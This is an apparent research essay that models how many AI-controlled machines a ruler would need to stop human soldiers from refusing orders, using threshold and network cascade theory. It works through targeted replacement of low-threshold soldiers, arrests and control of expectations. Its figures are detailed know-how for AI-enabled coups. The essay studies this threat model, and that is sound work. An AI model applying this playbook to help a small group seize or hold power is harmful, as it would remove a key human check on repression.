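Warnings about automated armies usually concern a ruler who no longer needs people. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that even dictators now depend on others to stay in power, and that machines able to replace soldiers fully could end that dependence by obeying one person or a small group. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) observes that security forces can refuse orders, both as organisations and as individuals, and that automation could weaken this check. Neither argument requires a cascade, because a ruler with enough machines to carry out the repression could ignore a refusal by every human soldier.

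The number of machines needed to do without human soldiers depends on the job and on what each machine can do. Suppose that clearing the streets takes 60% of the force's posts and that a machine does the work of one soldier. Doing without humans then requires machines in 60% of the posts, whichever soldiers they replace. In the bell-curve force, stalling the cascade requires machines in 4.1% of the posts with good targeting. Those machines could not clear the streets on their own. The order succeeds because the human soldiers in the other 95.9% of the posts obey.

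If soldiers count the machines, even random replacement would stall the cascade once machines filled 37% of the posts, before the 60% at which this ruler would no longer need soldiers. But if the machines were so capable that 30% of the posts were enough, the ruler could do without soldiers while, under random replacement, a cascade could still reach all the remaining soldiers. In either case, good targeting would stall the cascade before the ruler could do without soldiers.

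Relying on a stalled cascade is also much less secure for a ruler than having machines in most posts. A ruler with 5% machines commands an army that looks completely loyal, but 95% of it would refuse if about 8% did, and a single atrocity or rumour could push refusal to that level. With machines in 60% of the posts, the ruler could lose every human soldier and still have the order carried out. A small number of machines therefore protects the ruler only while nothing else pushes refusal past the crossing point, and the ruler may be unable to find out where that point is.

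### When a few machines are enough

The figure of 4.1% belongs to one bell curve. Keeping the average threshold at 25% and changing only the spread gives very different results.

| Standard deviation | Instigators | Targeted replacement that stalls the cascade (the slack) | Random replacement that stalls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 2.3% | 0.4% | 6% |
| 15% | 4.8% | 4.1% | 37% |
| 17.5% | 7.7% | 7.4% | 47% |
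| 20% | 10.6% | 10.5% | No sudden stop, but a steep fall near 50% |

A few machines are enough to stop a cascade that would only just have succeeded. If thresholds have a standard deviation of 12.5%, four well-placed machines per thousand soldiers would stop it. At 20%, the ruler would have to find and replace more than a tenth of the force.

In the wider distributions, the slack is almost the same as the share of instigators because the curve comes closest to the diagonal very near zero. But in Ishikawa and Fontanari's crowd with thresholds centred on 50%, the curve comes closest at about 25% participation. That crowd has 12% instigators but only about 0.75% slack. Turning 1% of the population from instigators into people who never act would cut participation from 100% to about 21%. So a force can have more than twice as many instigators as the first bell-curve force and still be five times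 easier to stall, because too few people have thresholds between about 10% and 25%. A stall there would still leave a fifth of the force refusing, which might be enough to defeat the order.

Some forces have no narrow point at the low end. Suppose 20% of soldiers are instigators, who would refuse alone, and everyone else's thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Replacing instigators with machines then reduces refusal by five times the number replaced. If machines replace instigators making up 5% of the force, 75% of the force still refuses, and if they replace 10%, half does. Refusal falls steadily, with no sudden collapse at a small number of machines, and disappears only when machines hold all of the instigators' posts, a fifth of the force.

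Simulations with more realistic social ties also find that participation is harder to suppress when more people are willing to act with little company. Siegel compared populations of 1,000 that all reached high participation when nobody interfered. Participation collapsed under even slow removal of participants if it depended on a fairly small number of highly motivated people. When many people needed little encouragement, others replaced those removed and participation declined gradually. Efferson and colleagues likewise found that the number of others who followed a campaign depended far more on the initial distribution of thresholds than on the campaign's size or choice of targets. The choice of targets made a substantial difference only when the initial thresholds were roughly balanced between willing and resistant. If armies are similar, a ruler's few machines would matter most in a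 force that might or might not have defected without them.

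## Theory: Watts's condition for cascades in a network

The formulas for cutting off the low end of the threshold distribution assume that everyone in the force sees everyone else. Soldiers spread through a city each see only a few colleagues, so refusal can spread only along chains of people who can see one another. Watts (2002), in *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, worked out when one person's action can spread through a large network of this kind. The model is general and meant to cover fads, collective action and power grid failures, but this section describes it in terms of refusal.

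### The model

Each person in Watts's model watches some of the others, called neighbours. The share of people with exactly k neighbours is p_k, and the average number of neighbours is z. Links are random and run both ways. The network is sparse, meaning each person watches only a tiny part of it. Thresholds are fractions of a person's neighbours, so someone with eight neighbours and a threshold of 25% refuses once two of them do. At the start one randomly chosen person refuses, and nobody who has refused goes back to obeying.

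A person is **vulnerable** if a single refusing neighbour can tip them, which requires a threshold of at most 1/k, where k is their number of neighbours. Someone with a threshold of 20% is vulnerable with four neighbours, because one refusal is 25% of the group, but not with ten, because one refusal is only 10%. Vulnerability therefore depends on how many neighbours a person has as well as on their threshold. A sentry posted with two others is easier to tip than the same sentry in a crowded barracks. Watts calls people who need two or more refusing neighbours **stable**.

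A lone refuser matters more in such a sparse network than in a large force where everyone sees everyone. A soldier with four neighbours sees a quarter of them refuse when one does, however large the army is, whereas a soldier who can see an entire army of 100,000 sees only 0.001% of it refuse.

### Counting how many people each refuser tips

Early in a cascade, a refuser's neighbours are unlikely to know each other or to have met another refuser. Each neighbour therefore usually sees only one refusal, which is enough to make only vulnerable people join. Whether refusal spreads then depends on how many more vulnerable people each new refuser reaches.

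Suppose we follow a link from a refuser to one of their neighbours. The chance that this neighbour has k neighbours of their own is kp_k/z, not p_k, because a person with eight links is twice as likely to be at the end of a given link as a person with four. The chance that such a neighbour is vulnerable is F(1/k), the share of people with thresholds of 1/k or less. If the neighbour does refuse, the refusal can travel along k − 1 further links, since one of the k leads back to where it came from. Multiplying these three quantities, and adding up over all values of k, gives the average number of new links that carry refusal onwards. Refusal can keep spreading if that average is above one, or equivalently if

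Σ k(k − 1)F(1/k)p_k > z

This is Watts's **cascade condition**. If everyone has exactly four neighbours, it reduces to 3F(1/4) > 1, so more than a third of the force must have thresholds of 25% or less. If everyone has eleven neighbours, more than a tenth must have thresholds of about 9% or less.

In *Interplay Between Network Heterogeneity and Activation Thresholds in Global Cascades*, Meador-Woodruff and Ghoshal (2026) call the average the "mean reproduction number", by analogy with the number of people each patient infects in an epidemic. They point out that a value above one makes a very large cascade possible but does not give its probability or final size.

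### The cascade window

With more neighbours, a refusal can spread to more people (the k(k − 1) in the condition), but a single neighbour's refusal is less likely to make each person refuse (the F(1/k)). Watts found that global cascades, those that reach a sizeable fraction of even a very large network, occur only in a middle range of connectivity called the cascade window.

Watts tested this on simulated networks of 10,000 people who all had the same threshold, starting each run with one active person. He linked pairs of people at random, so the number of neighbours per person followed a Poisson distribution (most people have close to the average number). With a threshold of 18%, anyone with five neighbours or fewer is vulnerable, and the cascade condition holds when z is between just over 1 and about 5.8. In the simulations, cascades occurred over a very similar but slightly wider range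 of z.

Near the lower edge of the window, the network is barely connected. Cascades there come in all sizes, though small ones are far more common, and the people with the most neighbours are much more likely than others to set off a large one. Near the upper edge, most refusals die out because they reach people with too many obedient neighbours to join in. Very rarely, one reaches the connected group of vulnerable people and spreads to almost the entire network. Watts saw this happen once in a set of 1,000 trials near the upper edge. The network had looked highly stable until then, and the shock that set off the cascade was indistinguishable from the others. An army in this position could get through many small acts of disobedience without trouble, but its commanders would learn little from them about whether the next one would spread.

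Watts also drew the thresholds from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 or 10 percentage points. This widened the window, making the system less stable. Varying the number of neighbours made it more stable. People who are vulnerable only because they have few neighbours can pass a refusal on to only a few others, whereas a low threshold can make someone vulnerable even if they have many neighbours.

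### The instigator and the people who carry the cascade

Watts borrowed two terms from research on how innovations spread. Innovators act first, and early adopters are the vulnerable people who follow a single example. Nothing spreads unless the innovators are linked to a connected group of early adopters, and Watts suggested that success may depend less on the innovators than on how that group is connected. Members of the stable majority join later, once each has seen several refusals. In the simulations, the proportion of initial refusers who set off a global cascade closely matched the proportion of people in or next to the main vulnerable group.

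Ormerod and Evans (2011), in *Ex ante prediction of cascade sizes on networks of agents*, tried to predict the size of simulated cascades from features of the people and their connections. They concluded that a small number of easily influenced people drives large cascades, though the features explained only 32% of the variation on average in random networks and 46% in networks with a few very well-connected members.

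This changes which soldiers matter to a ruler. The first refusal in Watts's model does not depend on anyone's threshold, and in an army it could come from a panicking conscript or a misheard order. Even if the ruler replaced every soldier whose threshold was zero, such an accident could still start a cascade as long as the vulnerable soldiers remained connected. A ruler who broke up the vulnerable group could tolerate a few instigators, because they would refuse almost alone.

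### Machines that soldiers count as colleagues

The replacement figures from here on are new calculations based on Watts's condition, not published results. They all assume a very large Poisson network, and the first set also assumes that soldiers treat a machine as a neighbour who obeyed. As in a fully visible force, targeted replacement reduces F(1/k) to max(F(1/k) − q, 0), and random replacement reduces it to (1 − q)F(1/k).

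Ruan, Iñiguez and colleagues (2015) studied a close match to the random case in *Kinetics of social contagion*. They modified Watts's model so that a randomly chosen share of people never adopt an innovation, though their neighbours still count them among their contacts. The cascade condition contains the same factor, one minus the share of people who never adopt, and the cascade window shrank accordingly in simulations of 10,000 people.

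If thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the condition fails even before anyone is replaced. F(1/k) is then 1/k, so the sum is z − 1 + p₀, where p₀ is the share of people with no neighbours. This is always less than z. With four neighbours on average, each refuser tips only about 0.75 others. The full riot in Granovetter's crowd therefore depends on everyone seeing the whole crowd.

Spreading the thresholds evenly from 0 to 50% doubles the sum. With z = 4, the sum is 6.04, so each refuser tips about 1.5 others and a global cascade is possible. Targeted replacement subtracts qz², or 16q, from the sum. This lowers it to 4, which ends global cascades, when machines hold about 13% of the posts. Random replacement must reach about 34% to do the same. If machines replace the half of the force least willing to refuse, each refuser still tips about 1.4 others, and global cascades end only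 when machines hold about 74% of the posts.

The advantage of targeting grows quickly with the number of colleagues each soldier watches.

| Average number of neighbours | Targeted replacement that ends global cascades | Random replacement that ends them |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13% | 34% |
| 10 | 8% | 44% |
| 20 | 4.5% | 47% |

In a densely connected force, one refusal can tip only soldiers with very low thresholds, and targeted replacement removes exactly those soldiers. When machines fill the 8% of posts with the lowest thresholds, the lowest remaining threshold is 4%, so nobody with more than 25 neighbours is vulnerable. Random replacement leaves some very low thresholds in place however many machines there are.

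Meador-Woodruff and Ghoshal's analysis helps explain the pattern. They found that the effect of adding links to a network depends on how many people have thresholds close to zero. If thresholds are heavily concentrated near zero, additional links keep making cascades easier. If few are near zero, additional links eventually make cascades from a single person impossible. An even spread of thresholds is exactly on the boundary between these cases, and the number of people each refuser tips levels off (at two, in this example). Removing the people with the lowest thresholds moves the force into the case where additional links eventually prevent cascades from a single person.

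A sparse network can also make targeting harder. In the bell-curve force with a standard deviation of 15%, the share of the force that targeting must replace rises from 4.1% when everyone sees everyone to about 10% when each soldier has four neighbours. Machines have replaced all the instigators well before that point, but an accidental refusal could still spread because one refuser is a large share of the few neighbours a soldier sees.

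### Machines that soldiers ignore

If soldiers count only people, replacing a soldier with a machine removes that soldier from the network. The remaining soldiers have fewer neighbours, so each neighbour who refuses is a larger share of the total. For the same force, with thresholds from 0 to 50% and four neighbours on average, all three kinds of replacement then need more machines.

| Whose posts the machines take | Share that ends global cascades if soldiers count the machines | Share if soldiers ignore them |
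|---|---|---|
| People with the lowest thresholds | 13% | 18% |
| People chosen at random | 34% | 60% |
| People with the highest thresholds | 74% | 75% |

*On Watts' Cascade Model with Random Link Weights* (2012) extends the cascade condition to networks in which some neighbours have more influence than others. It would be a starting point for modelling soldiers who give a machine's behaviour less weight than a fellow soldier's.

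In some forces, replacing soldiers with machines can make a cascade possible where none was before, if the remaining soldiers ignore the machines. Suppose every soldier has a threshold of 18% and soldiers have seven neighbours on average. Only about 30% of them have five neighbours or fewer, each refuser tips about 0.6 others, and refusal dies out. If machines replace a random 30% of the force, the average number of human neighbours falls to 4.9, which is inside the cascade window. About 63% of the remaining soldiers are then vulnerable, and each refuser tips about 1.4 others. Randomly replacing between about 18% and 85% of this force would have the same effect. Above 85%, the network of humans breaks into small, disconnected groups. If soldiers counted the machines as neighbours, the same replacement would only make cascades less likely.

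In a related result, Cachero (2026) found in *Compounding Vulnerability* that removing the best-connected members of a network can make cascades larger. The simulated networks had 2,000 members with four neighbours on average, but a few members had dozens, and everyone had a threshold of 22%. A cascade started by a single active member reached an average of 0.86% of the network, and 23.1% after Cachero removed the 10% of members with the most neighbours. Those members had limited the spread because one active neighbour out of dozens was not enough to activate them.

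Deleting a hub removes its resistance but also destroys its links, and a further experiment separated these two effects. Keeping the hubs but making them easy to tip produced average cascades of 96.5%, far more than deleting them. Making the hubs more resistant changed almost nothing, because they already blocked nearly all spread. Replacing such hubs with machines that soldiers still counted would presumably also change little, while machines that soldiers ignored could allow a cascade.

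Cachero did not see the jump in random networks with the same average number of neighbours. The two results are compatible, because the random network in the calculation above starts with seven neighbours, well outside its cascade window, and its thresholds are lower than Cachero's. Both models assume that a soldier who loses a human neighbour does not start watching somebody else. If soldiers re-formed into smaller human squads, they could keep as many human neighbours as before, and the network would not thin out.

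### More than one refuser at the start

Watts's condition applies to cascades that start from one refuser, or from a group so small that its members share no neighbours. Gleeson and Cahalane (2007), in *Seed size strongly affects cascades on random networks*, calculated what happens when the initial group, the seed, is a fixed fraction of the network. They found that whether a global cascade occurs depends sensitively on the seed's size, because two initial refusers can share a neighbour who would have resisted either of them alone. They also note that when thresholds follow a bell curve, the network can supply its own seed, because some of its actors are instigators.

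Whitney (2009), in *A Dynamic Model Of Cascades On Random Networks With A Threshold Rule*, studied a network of 4,500 people with an average of 11.5 neighbours, where only people with four neighbours or fewer were vulnerable. One active person could not start a cascade. A random seed of about 215 people, just under 5% of the network, started one in roughly a fifth of attempts. Somewhat smaller seeds always failed and somewhat larger ones always succeeded. Near the critical size, some cascades dwindled almost to nothing for several steps before growing to include nearly everybody, so a commander watching one could easily conclude too early that it was over.

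Gleeson and Cahalane's equations also show how secure a ruler would be after targeted replacement. In the force with four neighbours on average and thresholds from 0 to 50%, putting machines in the 13% of posts with the lowest thresholds prevents one refuser from starting a global cascade. The table gives the share of the whole force that must initially refuse, and keep refusing, to start one anyway. These initial refusers are human soldiers chosen at random.

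| Machines in the lowest posts | Seed needed in the network | Seed needed if everyone sees everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | About 0.2% | 7.5% |
| 20% | About 2% | 10% |

With 15% machines, about twenty refusers in a force of 10,000 would be enough to start a cascade. The same thresholds are much safer for the ruler under full visibility, because every soldier then sees that the refusers are a small minority of the whole force. In the network, some soldiers are by chance connected to one or two refusers, who make up a quarter or half of everyone those soldiers can see. So a lone refuser stops being dangerous to this ruler at 13% machines, but a ruler who feared a small organised group would want a much higher share.

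The figures also assume an unlimited number of soldiers, but in finite networks cascades can occur beyond the theoretical upper edge of the window. Whitney's *Exploring Watts' Cascade Boundary* examined how this happens in networks of 2,000 to 36,000 people. In one typical setting, only about 18% of people were vulnerable, and nearly half of those had no vulnerable neighbour, yet a single active person still tipped the whole network once in several hundred tries.

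These cascades spread from one small vulnerable group to another through stable people who needed to see exactly two others join. Two vulnerable people who had joined would share such a neighbour, who then carried the cascade into another group. In one of Whitney's runs, 145 vulnerable people and 155 stable ones had joined by the twelfth step. Stable people were therefore essential almost from the beginning, and targeted replacement removes few of them until it has replaced the people with the lowest thresholds. The effect weakens as the network grows, so it matters more for a brigade than for a national army.

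Refusals may also keep occurring over time. When Ruan and colleagues let people adopt spontaneously at any constant rate, however low, adoption eventually reached everyone who was able to adopt. A large share of people who never adopt greatly slowed the spread but did not prevent it. An operation that lasts one afternoon may end long before adoption spreads far.

### Squads, separate units and commanders

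Random networks contain almost no closed triangles, in which two of a person's neighbours also watch each other, while squads consist almost entirely of them. Triangles are short loops, and Gleeson and Cahalane's method of calculation requires a network with almost none. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) applied the method to language-model agents deciding whether to share a post. It reproduced simulations on random networks and on networks with a few highly connected agents, but clustered networks violate its assumption.

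Hackett, Melnik and Gleeson (2010), in *Cascades on a class of clustered random networks*, extended the theory to networks with triangles and found that triangles can help or hinder a cascade. Suppose one person refuses and two of their neighbours also watch each other. The link between those two is wasted in one respect, because it leads to nobody new. But if one of them joins, the other sees two refusals and may join as well. Hackett and colleagues showed that triangles help when

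F₂ − F₁ > 1/(z − 2)

where F₁ is the chance that one refusing neighbour is enough to tip a person, and F₂ is the chance that two are. With everyone having the same number of neighbours and thresholds on a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, triangles made cascades larger when people had more than 3 and fewer than 29 neighbours. They made them smaller outside that range.

A squad of nine, in which each soldier watches the other eight, falls within it. Targeted replacement lowers F₁ and F₂ by the same amount q, as long as q is smaller than F₁, so the difference between them stays the same, whereas random replacement shrinks it. In close squads, targeted replacement may therefore do less to stop refusal from spreading than the calculations for random networks suggest. The evidence is thin, because the networks in the study contain separate triangles rather than whole squads in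 which everyone watches everyone. McSweeney (2015), in *Single-Seed Cascades on Clustered Networks*, studied cascades that start with one person in networks made up entirely of triangles, and also had to include people who need two active neighbours among those who can join early.

*Degree-targeted cascades in modular, degree-heterogeneous networks* (2020) studied networks of groups with fewer links between them than within them. A cascade could spread from one group to another only above a critical level of interconnection, and this level was the same whichever members started the cascade. In a larger force, refusal might therefore spread through a whole battalion and stop there. If so, a ruler could gain as much by keeping units apart, or by using machines for the jobs that bring them into contact, as by searching for soldiers with low thresholds.

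Commanders fit the model worst. Links in Watts's model run both ways, so anyone whom many people watch must also watch many people, and is therefore hard to tip. An officer, however, may watch two superiors while forty subordinates watch the officer. If one superior refused, half the people the officer watches would be refusing, and if the officer then refused too, forty people would see it. The model excludes people who are both easy to tip and widely watched, yet a few such officers might spread refusal further than any number of vulnerable privates. If so, replacing the privates would do less than the calculations suggest, and replacing the officers would do more.

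The review *Robustness and resilience of complex networks* (2025) lists later versions of the cascade condition for networks that change over time, networks with several layers, and networks in which well-connected people tend to know one another. *Cascades on Networks with Functional Structure* (2025) simulates networks of a million members in which influence between parts of the network runs in only one direction. Cascades from a single starting point came in two distinct sizes, but the standard calculation of average behaviour revealed only the larger one. In an army with one-way influence between ranks, the same order and thresholds could likewise produce either a local or a general mutiny, depending on where the first refusal occurred.

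## Simulation and game theory: random behaviour and foresight

The calculations so far assume that soldiers follow their thresholds exactly and that the thresholds of those who remain stay the same after machines arrive. Neither assumption is realistic. Soldiers panic, misjudge numbers and guess what their colleagues are about to do, and a soldier who stands beside a machine may become more or less willing to refuse. Relaxing these assumptions can change the number of machines a ruler needs by up to a factor of ten. As before, the figures for forces with machines are new calculations, not published results.

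### Soldiers who act partly at random

Macy and Evtushenko replaced exact thresholds with a probability of acting. If a person's threshold is T and L is the share of the group that acted at the previous step, both in percent, the person acts with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(m(T − L)))

The number m sets how closely people follow their thresholds, and the main simulations use m = 0.2. Someone whose threshold is exactly met then has an even chance of acting. A person who is 10 points short of their threshold still acts 12% of the time, falling to 2% at 20 points short and below 0.1% at 35. Mistakes in the other direction are equally common, so someone whose threshold is exceeded by 10 points stays out 12% of the time. Averaged over all possible gaps between T and L, people do the wrong thing about 3% of the time. People can also drop out again, because otherwise everyone would eventually join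 by mistake and never leave.

The simulations used random groups of 100 people, with thresholds drawn from Granovetter's critical bell curve, which has a standard deviation of 12.2. When thresholds are exact, cascades reach nearly everyone in only a quarter of such groups. With noisy thresholds, practically every group reached 100% within about 25 steps, so adding randomness to individuals made the group more predictable. Macy and Evtushenko also tested sharp thresholds, with people acting against their own threshold 3% of the time. Cascades again got past the gaps that had stopped them, so the smooth shape of the probability curve was not the reason.

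Mistakes in opposite directions tend not to cancel out. At the start, almost nobody is acting, so nearly all the mistakes are people joining too early. Later, when most people have joined, someone who drops out by mistake usually returns at the next step, because participation is far above their threshold.

In a large group, the logistic rule has the same effect as each person drawing a new exact threshold at every step, spread around their usual one with a standard deviation of π/(m√3), or about 9.1 points. Combining this with the original standard deviation of 12.2 gives √(12.2² + 9.1²), or about 15.2. An average error of 3% is enough to turn a group on the edge of stalling into one with a slack of about 4 points.

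The effect of random behaviour depends heavily on group size. In groups of 1,000, cascades with noise reached everyone within about ten steps, while average participation was 26% when people followed their thresholds exactly. Groups of ten stayed unpredictable even with noise. After 100 steps, the standard deviation of their outcomes was 21 percentage points, compared with 27 without noise. A small group has fewer people who might join by mistake before their threshold is met, and chance leaves wider gaps between its members' thresholds. A squad is about this size, so random behaviour is a much better reason to expect refusal somewhere in a division than in any particular squad.

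Noise can also make up for missing instigators, which Macy and Evtushenko call "spontaneous instigation". With an average threshold of 25 and a standard deviation of 10, fewer than one person in a hundred acts if everyone follows their threshold exactly. Noise raises the effective standard deviation to about 13.5, past the critical point, and nearly everyone joins. Across all the bell curves in the simulations, noise allowed some cascades to succeed that would otherwise have failed, and never stopped one that would have succeeded. Macy and Evtushenko conclude that organisers of a small group with little time should make sure the instigators turn up, while organisers of a large group can worry less about instigators and more about how much people care.

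In the evenly spaced crowd with one threshold missing at random, however, noise made the outcome somewhat easier to predict, but average participation fell slightly, staying near half. Mistakes help a group get past a narrow gap in thresholds if many people are willing to join once it is crossed. The evenly spaced crowd has no such reserve, because each new participant brings in only one more.

### Machines in a force that makes mistakes

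Targeted replacement requires more machines when behaviour is random. The table shows how many more for a force whose thresholds follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15%, assuming only the soldiers make mistakes.

| How soldiers behave | Targeted replacement that stalls the cascade | Random replacement that stalls it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact thresholds | 4.1% | 37% |
| Logistic rule with m = 0.2 | About 10% | About 47% |

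Noise weakens targeting more because targeting relies on the most willing soldiers refusing first. With noise, about 7.6% of this force refuses at the first step, though only 4.8% are instigators, and many of the extra refusers have thresholds of 5% or 10%. The ruler has to replace many of these people too. Sharp thresholds with a flat 3% error rate give a figure in between, about 7%.

With machines in the lowest 12% of posts, the cascade stalls, but between 3% and 4% of the force still refuses at any moment without drawing in the rest. A commander would see constant, low-level disobedience. In Granovetter's evenly spaced crowd, by contrast, noise does almost nothing to undo targeted replacement. Even with noise, refusal stays at about 0.7% of the crowd when machines hold the ten lowest posts.

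These results depend on how erratic soldiers are. With m = 1, the least random of the noisy rules that Macy and Evtushenko tried, each threshold varies by less than two points and targeted replacement again needs only a little over 4%. Nobody has measured m for soldiers facing an order to fire. Training and fear of punishment probably make them less erratic than people in a crowd, although confusion and exhaustion have the opposite effect.

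The noise can represent literal randomness or anything affecting a soldier's willingness to refuse that the ruler cannot know beforehand, such as a phone call from home that morning. A ruler who fills posts according to past behaviour can remove the soldiers who are usually most willing to refuse, but cannot screen out whoever happens to be most willing on the day.

### Friends

Friendship is another source of irregularity. Granovetter's simulations of friendship also covered the crowd with nobody at threshold 1, in which only the instigator riots without friendship effects. Friendships sometimes let the riot spread despite this gap, but it rarely grew beyond five to ten people.

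The effect was largest when people knew about a quarter of the crowd on average, which Granovetter could not easily explain. Part of the reason may be that friends who hold back also count for more. Suppose friends count three times as much as strangers, and a person with a threshold of 2% is friends with the instigator. If that person has 25 friends in the crowd of 100, the instigator's share is 3 parts in 150, exactly 2%, so the person joins. With 40 friends, the share is only 3 in 180, and the person does not join. People with few friends, though, are unlikely to know the instigator.

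Random mistakes do much more than friendship to spread refusal through a crowd, because they create new refusals at every step. Friendship only adds weight to refusals that have already happened. If a machine replaces the instigator and nobody else refuses first, counting a friend's refusal ten times over has no effect, because there are no refusals to count.

### Arresting the first refusers

Nobody in Macy and Evtushenko's simulations is punished for a mistake. A person who joins too early is visible to everyone at the next step and can then drop out. In a real platoon, a soldier who lowers a rifle too early may be arrested before the others notice.

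Suppose commanders remove a share a of refusers in each round before their colleagues see them, and fill the empty posts with similar soldiers. If v is the share of the force visibly refusing and G is the threshold distribution widened by noise, then

v(t + 1) = (1 − a)G[v(t)]

This is the formula for random replacement with a in place of q. In the force with an average threshold of 25% and a standard deviation of 12.2%, noisy refusal spreads to nearly everybody if commanders catch fewer than about 38% of refusers in time, and stalls if they catch more.

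If commanders arrest every refuser in time, the other soldiers never see a refusal. About 5% of the force refuses in the first round and disappears. If the commanders leave those posts empty or give them to machines, fewer soldiers refuse in later rounds, because the arrests have removed mostly low-threshold people. Fast arrests then have the same effect as targeted replacement, but the ruler doesn't need to know anyone's threshold in advance. Soldiers who have watched colleagues disappear would probably also make fewer mistakes.

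But arrests can also provoke people. Siegel, in *When Does Repression Work?*, simulated people who differ in how much they want to take part and in how much they influence others. Repression reduced participation by removing people, but it could also cause an angry backlash that increased participation. The size of both effects depended critically on the structure of the social network. For an army, this could mean that arresting one sergeant quiets a unit in which everyone follows that sergeant, but angers a close-knit unit in which any of ten friends might take the sergeant's place.

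Replacing a soldier before the order comes avoids much of this danger, since there is no arrest to anger the other soldiers. The soldier may just have moved to another job. So targeted replacement could be safer for a ruler than arresting the same people on the day, even when both remove the same thresholds from the force.

### Soldiers who think ahead

People in a threshold model respond to what others have already done. If soldiers instead think ahead and act on what they expect others to do, a refusal may not need an instigator.

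In the coordination game of *Collective Action and Constraints on Repression at the Endgame*, actors who would not refuse alone can all refuse together because each expects the others to. The study calls this the "logic of expectations" and distinguishes it from two more familiar restraints on repression, fear of sanctions and moral norms. It finds that this logic has the most potential in regimes between democracy and full autocracy, and suggests why legal rules might be especially effective there. For example, a court ruling that an order is illegal could change what all soldiers expect of each other at the same time, so none would have to refuse first.

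Leaders also think ahead, and a leader who expects disobedience is less likely to give the order. If a few machines made a leader confident of obedience, their main effect might be to prompt an order that the leader would otherwise not have given. Counting refusals before and after the machines arrived would miss this effect.

The bell-curve force with a standard deviation of 15% shows how foresight affects targeted replacement. Without machines, if everyone knows the distribution of thresholds, any soldier can work out in advance that refusal would spread from the instigators to the entire force. Universal refusal is the only expectation that would prove correct if everyone held it, so everyone can refuse at once without waiting to see others refuse.

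When machines fill the 5% of posts with the lowest thresholds, no remaining soldier is certain to refuse. Refusal is still possible, because the expectation that every human soldier will refuse is self-fulfilling, as is the expectation that none will. If soldiers expected slightly more than 8% of the force to refuse, that would set off the same upward reasoning, as would an actual one-off shock of that size. Machines would have to hold about 46% of the posts, starting with the lowest thresholds, before an expectation of universal refusal stopped being self-fulfilling.

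Foresight does not lead every force to refuse. In the squad of five with a machine in Adams's post, Evans needs four others to refuse, but only three other humans remain. Evans therefore obeys, regardless of what the others are expected to do. Davis, who needs three, can then count on at most two, and the same reasoning applies to Clark and then Baker. As in the evenly spaced crowd, the soldiers have no reason to expect that others will refuse.

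How soldiers form expectations therefore matters more than how many of them are instigators. Tyson and Smith's *Dual-Layered Coordination and Political Instability* models a regime's supporters and opponents together. Nobody observes what the others do. Each person sees a public signal and a private signal of the regime's strength, and supporters desert if their estimate of that strength falls below a certain level. The quality of the private signals can differ between the two groups. Public information has a disproportionate effect because people learn from it both about the regime and about what everyone else has heard. It affects both groups equally, even if one has much better private information, so a regime cannot reassure its supporters just by telling them privately that all is well.

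Because a parade of armed robots is public, it could persuade soldiers that a mutiny would fail and that their colleagues think so too, even before robots replace anyone. A robot that breaks down on live television might have the opposite effect.

According to the Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's *In Practice*, Gallopin's research suggests that the stance of a whole military can depend on a relatively small number of actors who know how to shape expectations by acting decisively. They can set off a cascade of defection or repression, and they need not be the people with the lowest thresholds. A colonel who would never mutiny alone, but whose first move everyone watches, may matter more than a dozen privates who would refuse orders whatever others did, and the colonel would remain if a ruler replaced only the privates.

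### An authority that can punish only one person

Foresight can also prevent refusal. Jehiel and Leduc (2025), in *On the Power of Reaction Time in Deterring Collective Actions*, study people who decide one after another whether to join a movement while an authority tries to deter them. Their main examples are activists, not soldiers. In their model, everyone has the same preferences, and joining is worthwhile only once at least N people take part.

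Without an authority, everybody joins if opportunities come quickly enough. The person who could bring the number to N will join, since that makes the movement worthwhile. The person before knows this and also joins. The same reasoning applies to each earlier person, back to the first, who joins to set off the rest even though the group has no instigator in Granovetter's terms.

Now suppose the authority can punish only one person, chosen at random from those who have joined, and the punishment is 4.5 times as bad as taking part in a successful movement is good. If four people have already joined, a fifth would face at most a one-in-five chance of punishment. The expected harm would be at most 0.9 times the benefit, so the fifth person would join anyway. The authority can no longer deter anyone at that point, so it has no reason to withhold the punishment.

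The fourth person can foresee that joining would make the authority punish someone immediately, and that they would have a one-in-four chance of being the one punished. Their expected loss would be 1.125 times the benefit, so at most three people ever join. If the movement needs at least four people to be worthwhile, the first person has no reason to start, so the threat of one punishment deters everyone, however large the group.

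The result depends on the authority reacting quickly and on people deciding in turn. If the authority reacts slowly, many more people join before it can act, so each person's risk shrinks and everybody joins. If people all choose at the same moment, the authority in this example can rule out a mass movement only if it can punish more than 22% of them. An order to fire a volley makes soldiers choose at almost the same moment, which makes it harder for the authority to rule out a mass refusal. But it also prevents soldiers from watching one another, so they need some other reason to expect a common refusal.

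Hiding the number of participants can backfire on the authority. *On dynamic deterrence in collective protests* (Jehiel and Leduc, 2026) models an authority that can repress a movement only once. When people can see how many have joined, the movement stays below the size at which punishment stops being effective. When they have only a vague signal of the number, the authority may delay, hoping to conceal that the movement has already passed this size. People eventually guess that it has, and in one possible outcome nearly all of them join. An army in which soldiers cannot see who has refused is therefore not necessarily safer for the ruler.

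Soldiers differ from anonymous protesters because their commanders know their names. Jehiel and Leduc show that an authority that can identify people, and can commit to punishing whoever joins first, deters everyone without having to react faster than they do. Nobody wants to be first if punishment is certain, even if it comes weeks later. This describes military discipline rather well, and it would make new instigators very hard to find once the natural ones have gone.

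The deterrent can fail when some people are fearless. In Jehiel and Leduc's model, fearless people ignore punishment but still want the movement to succeed, so they are not quite the same as instigators, who refuse even when nobody else does. If the authority cannot tell who is fearless, it has to punish each of them to keep its threat to the others credible. Once it has used up its capacity to punish, everyone else joins. To prevent this, it must be able to punish more people than there are fearless ones.

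Replacement by machines and punishment are substitutes in this model, so the ruler needs to replace only enough potential first refusers for ordinary discipline to handle the rest. If a force contains 40 fearless soldiers and the ruler can punish 30 people, the 40 exhaust the ruler's capacity and the rest of the force follows them in refusing. Replacing 11 of the 40 with machines leaves 29, which the ruler can handle.

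Jehiel and Leduc find that a ruler who can identify the fearless can also leave them alone, or nearly so, and reserve punishment for anyone else who joins. Only the fearless then act, and the movement stays small. They conclude that the ruler gains more from getting better at telling the two types apart than from a larger capacity to punish. Targeted replacement relies on the same information, so a ruler with good enough surveillance to target replacements might not need the machines.

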